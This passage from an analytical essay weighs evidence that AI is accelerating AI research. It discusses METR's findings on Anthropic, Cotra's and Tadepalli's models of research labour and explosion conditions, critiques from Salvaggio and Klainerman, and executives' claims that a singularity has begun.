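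So the doubling is probably real, at least for tasks with clear answers. But a line that becomes steeper once and then stays straight means that the company sped up and then held its new pace. METR thinks the pace may still be rising but hasn't shown that it is.

### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labour

A doubling may understate how much work the models do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her estimate has three stages:

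1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training computing. If half of the old progress came from software and only software has sped up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better software takes both researchers and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing does not grow any faster, progress rises only with the square root of research labour. Researchers would then have to do between 4 and 9 times as much work.
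3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That brings her estimate to about 10 times.

In informal polls that METR reviewed, Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model estimated that their own gain was about 12 times. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had estimated about half as much.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks. METR's own trials showed that programmers can badly misjudge the effect of AI on their work. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it meant doing four hours' work in every hour. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to the second stage. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, giving labour half the weight implies a little over 6 times the labour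 before the third stage, while giving it 70 percent implies less than 4 times.

Her larger worry is that the gains could compound. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which two years of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. This is the same pattern as Solomonoff's example, and a minimum time for each loop would remove the mathematical singularity. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current one.

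### Research without a score

Nearly all the evidence of superhuman research ability comes from work that software can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks this is a serious gap. Companies train their models by rewarding answers that software can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. Benchmarks measure the same kinds of work, so rising scores are weak evidence about abilities that software can't check.

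Salvaggio describes a test from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and draw conclusions without seeing the papers. The original researchers then graded the results, so the test did not rely on automatic marking. The agents handled the engineering but failed as researchers, because they did not respond well to feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

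The scoring rule probably explains the gap between this failure and the 97 percent that Claude's agents scored on weak supervision. Agents with a score to raise can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works, but without one they have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. The failure is also consistent with METR's finding that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training.

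Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that progress rarely depends on a brilliant idea. Researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at all of that. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, people could choose the directions while it did the rest. This is a good argument for fast progress but not for runaway progress, because if people do the judging, the time they take still limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

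### Tadepalli's two conditions

The economist Karthik Tadepalli built a model that includes this problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He criticises the usual growth equations for treating research labour as a single quantity. If enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one, some number of first-year students could replace the best AI researcher in the world, which he finds implausible.

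In his model, research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. Progress helps research in two ways. More capable AI can do more of the tasks, and more efficient AI can do more research on its existing tasks with the same computers. The numbers of people and computers stay fixed, as the runaway test requires.

Efficiency alone runs into the tasks that remain for people. The most research that a fixed staff can produce, even with unlimited AI labour, is

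$$R_{\max} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where L is the number of researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and the ceiling is the one from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software production was 0.25.

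| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 22 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 460 times | 134,000 times |

The ceiling rises as people move to the tasks that only they can do, but a company whose AI capability stays fixed eventually gets close to it. Raising capability alone also fails, because if the same computers do no more work in total, the company only spreads its AI labour over more tasks.

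Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when technology improves by 1 percent, and μ the percentage by which the people-only share of tasks shrinks. With λ and β as before, an explosion needs both

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The left condition concerns efficiency and reduces to the earlier rule that λ must exceed β when η is 1. The right condition concerns capability. A large surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other, because the smaller ratio determines the long-run pace.

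Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio, partly from METR's time horizons, at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Replacing 0.61 with 0.25 would lower it to about 1.8, which still meets the condition. He estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model with values drawn from these uncertainties, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs.

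Whether an explosion happens depends mostly on how fast AI software becomes more efficient, and existing estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. An explosion happened in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Anthropic probably has some of the best data on this question, but it redacted estimates of progress in algorithms.

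An explosion in this model can be gradual. At a ratio of 1.07, doubling all the research ever done would eventually raise the growth rate of technology by only about 5 percent. Growth would meet the formal definition of an explosion but take a very long time to look explosive. At a ratio of 2.52, if the capability ratio is at least as high, the same doubling would nearly triple the growth rate.

The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, which Cotra treats as half of what research requires, so 49 percent could be too high. Companies also keep buying computers, so real progress could accelerate even where the model shows it slowing down, but that acceleration would fail the runaway test.

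### Which "self" improves?

Whether any of this counts as self-improvement depends on what the "self" is, a question Salvaggio puts to the companies. An improvement loop needs a signal for identifying which changes are better. People currently choose most of those signals, and a model cannot produce equally good ones for every part of its own development.

If the "self" is one model, there is very little self-improvement. Claude Mythos Preview helps Anthropic's staff train a different model, which then takes over the work, but it does not change its own weights. Good's argument also has a machine designing its successor, but here the machine does only part of the designing. If the "self" is the whole company, it certainly improves itself, but so did Engelbart's laboratory. The runaway test avoids this dispute over terms because it has its own rule for what counts as part of the system.

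Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would work. Agents that run on the same model tend to converge on the same ideas, and feeding their output back in could amplify the noise. But the loops in use are not closed, because each experiment gives a result that the model did not invent. The agents' similarity is therefore more likely to waste effort than to make the loop collapse.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman takes a stricter view of autonomy in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He compares AI research with attempts to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the parts, but after seventy years nobody has made them sustain one another. He argues that a model that improves some components under human direction is similarly far from a self-sustaining process. He also asks what an AI could optimise that would lead it from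 Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

The comparison with cells is a useful warning against adding up partial successes, but it is weaker as a forecast because AI researchers already have a complete process that works. They can replace the people in it one task at a time while it keeps running, which nobody can do with a cell that has never lived. His question about general relativity is harder to answer. An explosion might not need a change of that size, since ordinary improvements could produce large gains, but it might stall without one if present methods stop producing progress. Anthropic considers that possible but unlikely.

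### Forecasts after METR's report

Close observers of AI had disagreed for years about what to make of its use in research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some who see it as evidence that full automation is coming and others who see an ordinary extension of existing software. METR's report moved several people towards the first view. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and now considers superintelligence within one or two years much more likely than before. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

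Salvaggio quotes a more specific prediction from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. Patel thinks AI is a couple of months from matching the best human AI researchers and will match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. The first part will soon be easy to check. If it comes true, AI capability will no longer limit AI research, though whether progress runs away would still depend on Tadepalli's efficiency condition.

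Lorica (2026) is more cautious, accepting in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that AI helps researchers build better AI faster but stressing how little METR could publish. According to 80,000 Hours, Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result and came away convinced, even though his own model puts the chance of an explosion at no more than 50%.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

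Some company heads had announced a singularity well before this evidence appeared. In February 2025 Elon Musk wrote that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and in June Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Klainerman quotes both and traces the metaphor to Vinge's 1983 essay, which compared the transition to the centre of a black hole.

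Musk's sentence appears to rely on the prediction test, since nobody outside an event horizon can see past it. He names no mechanism and no sign that would show the horizon had been crossed. A traveller crossing the event horizon of a large black hole would not notice anything unusual, so the metaphor lets someone announce a singularity even when nothing seems to have changed.

Because Altman used the word "takeoff", his claim must also meet the runaway test, and the timing counts against it. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic began about four months after he wrote. METR's trial found that the models of early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. OpenAI may have had better unreleased models, but no public evidence showed AI speeding up its own development at that rate.

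Jack Clark of Anthropic was more careful. In May 2026 he put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without help, so he was treating this as yet to happen. Such autonomy would not by itself meet the runaway test, because a system could build its successors at a steady pace. Patel's forecast for 2030 concerns the superhuman test, but it describes AI that matches the best experts, and Good's standard requires far surpassing them.

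### The companies against the three tests

The AI companies of 2026 come closer to meeting the superhuman test than any other real case. Claude beats skilled people by a wide margin at speeding up training code, and OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Both are large achievements, but on questions whose answers people can check. Agents failed at open-ended research when the people who had done the original studies graded them. A company can rely on its own researchers' judgement for the work its models cannot do, but the combined system is then only as good as those researchers at that work, so it does not far surpass the most capable people across intellectual work in general.

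The runaway test is the hardest to decide. AI at Anthropic helps to produce better AI, the better AI helps more, and the pace has roughly doubled. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But the test also requires the number of people and the supply of computers to stay constant, and both have grown. Anthropic buys or rents the computers that run its agents, so any part of the gain that came from running more agents on more computers counts as outside input. Gains from better efficiency would count as internal, but the published evidence does not separate the two.

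The acceleration would also have to continue over several loops. After one year, a doubled pace could be either the start of a runaway or a move to a faster steady pace. On this evidence the companies have not passed the test, but they have a plausible way to pass it without more people, which Engelbart's laboratory and the open-source projects of the 2000s did not. If progress on a fixed set of computers repeatedly sped up over several generations of models, with no additional staff, that would be strong evidence that they had passed.

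Forecasts of AI itself have done poorly this year, as Greenblatt's admission shows, but their errors are smaller than they seem. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of runaway AI research, predicted a speed-up of this size in early 2027, so it was off by only a few months. Models of wages, populations and elections have not failed, and American productivity was still growing at an ordinary rate in late 2026.
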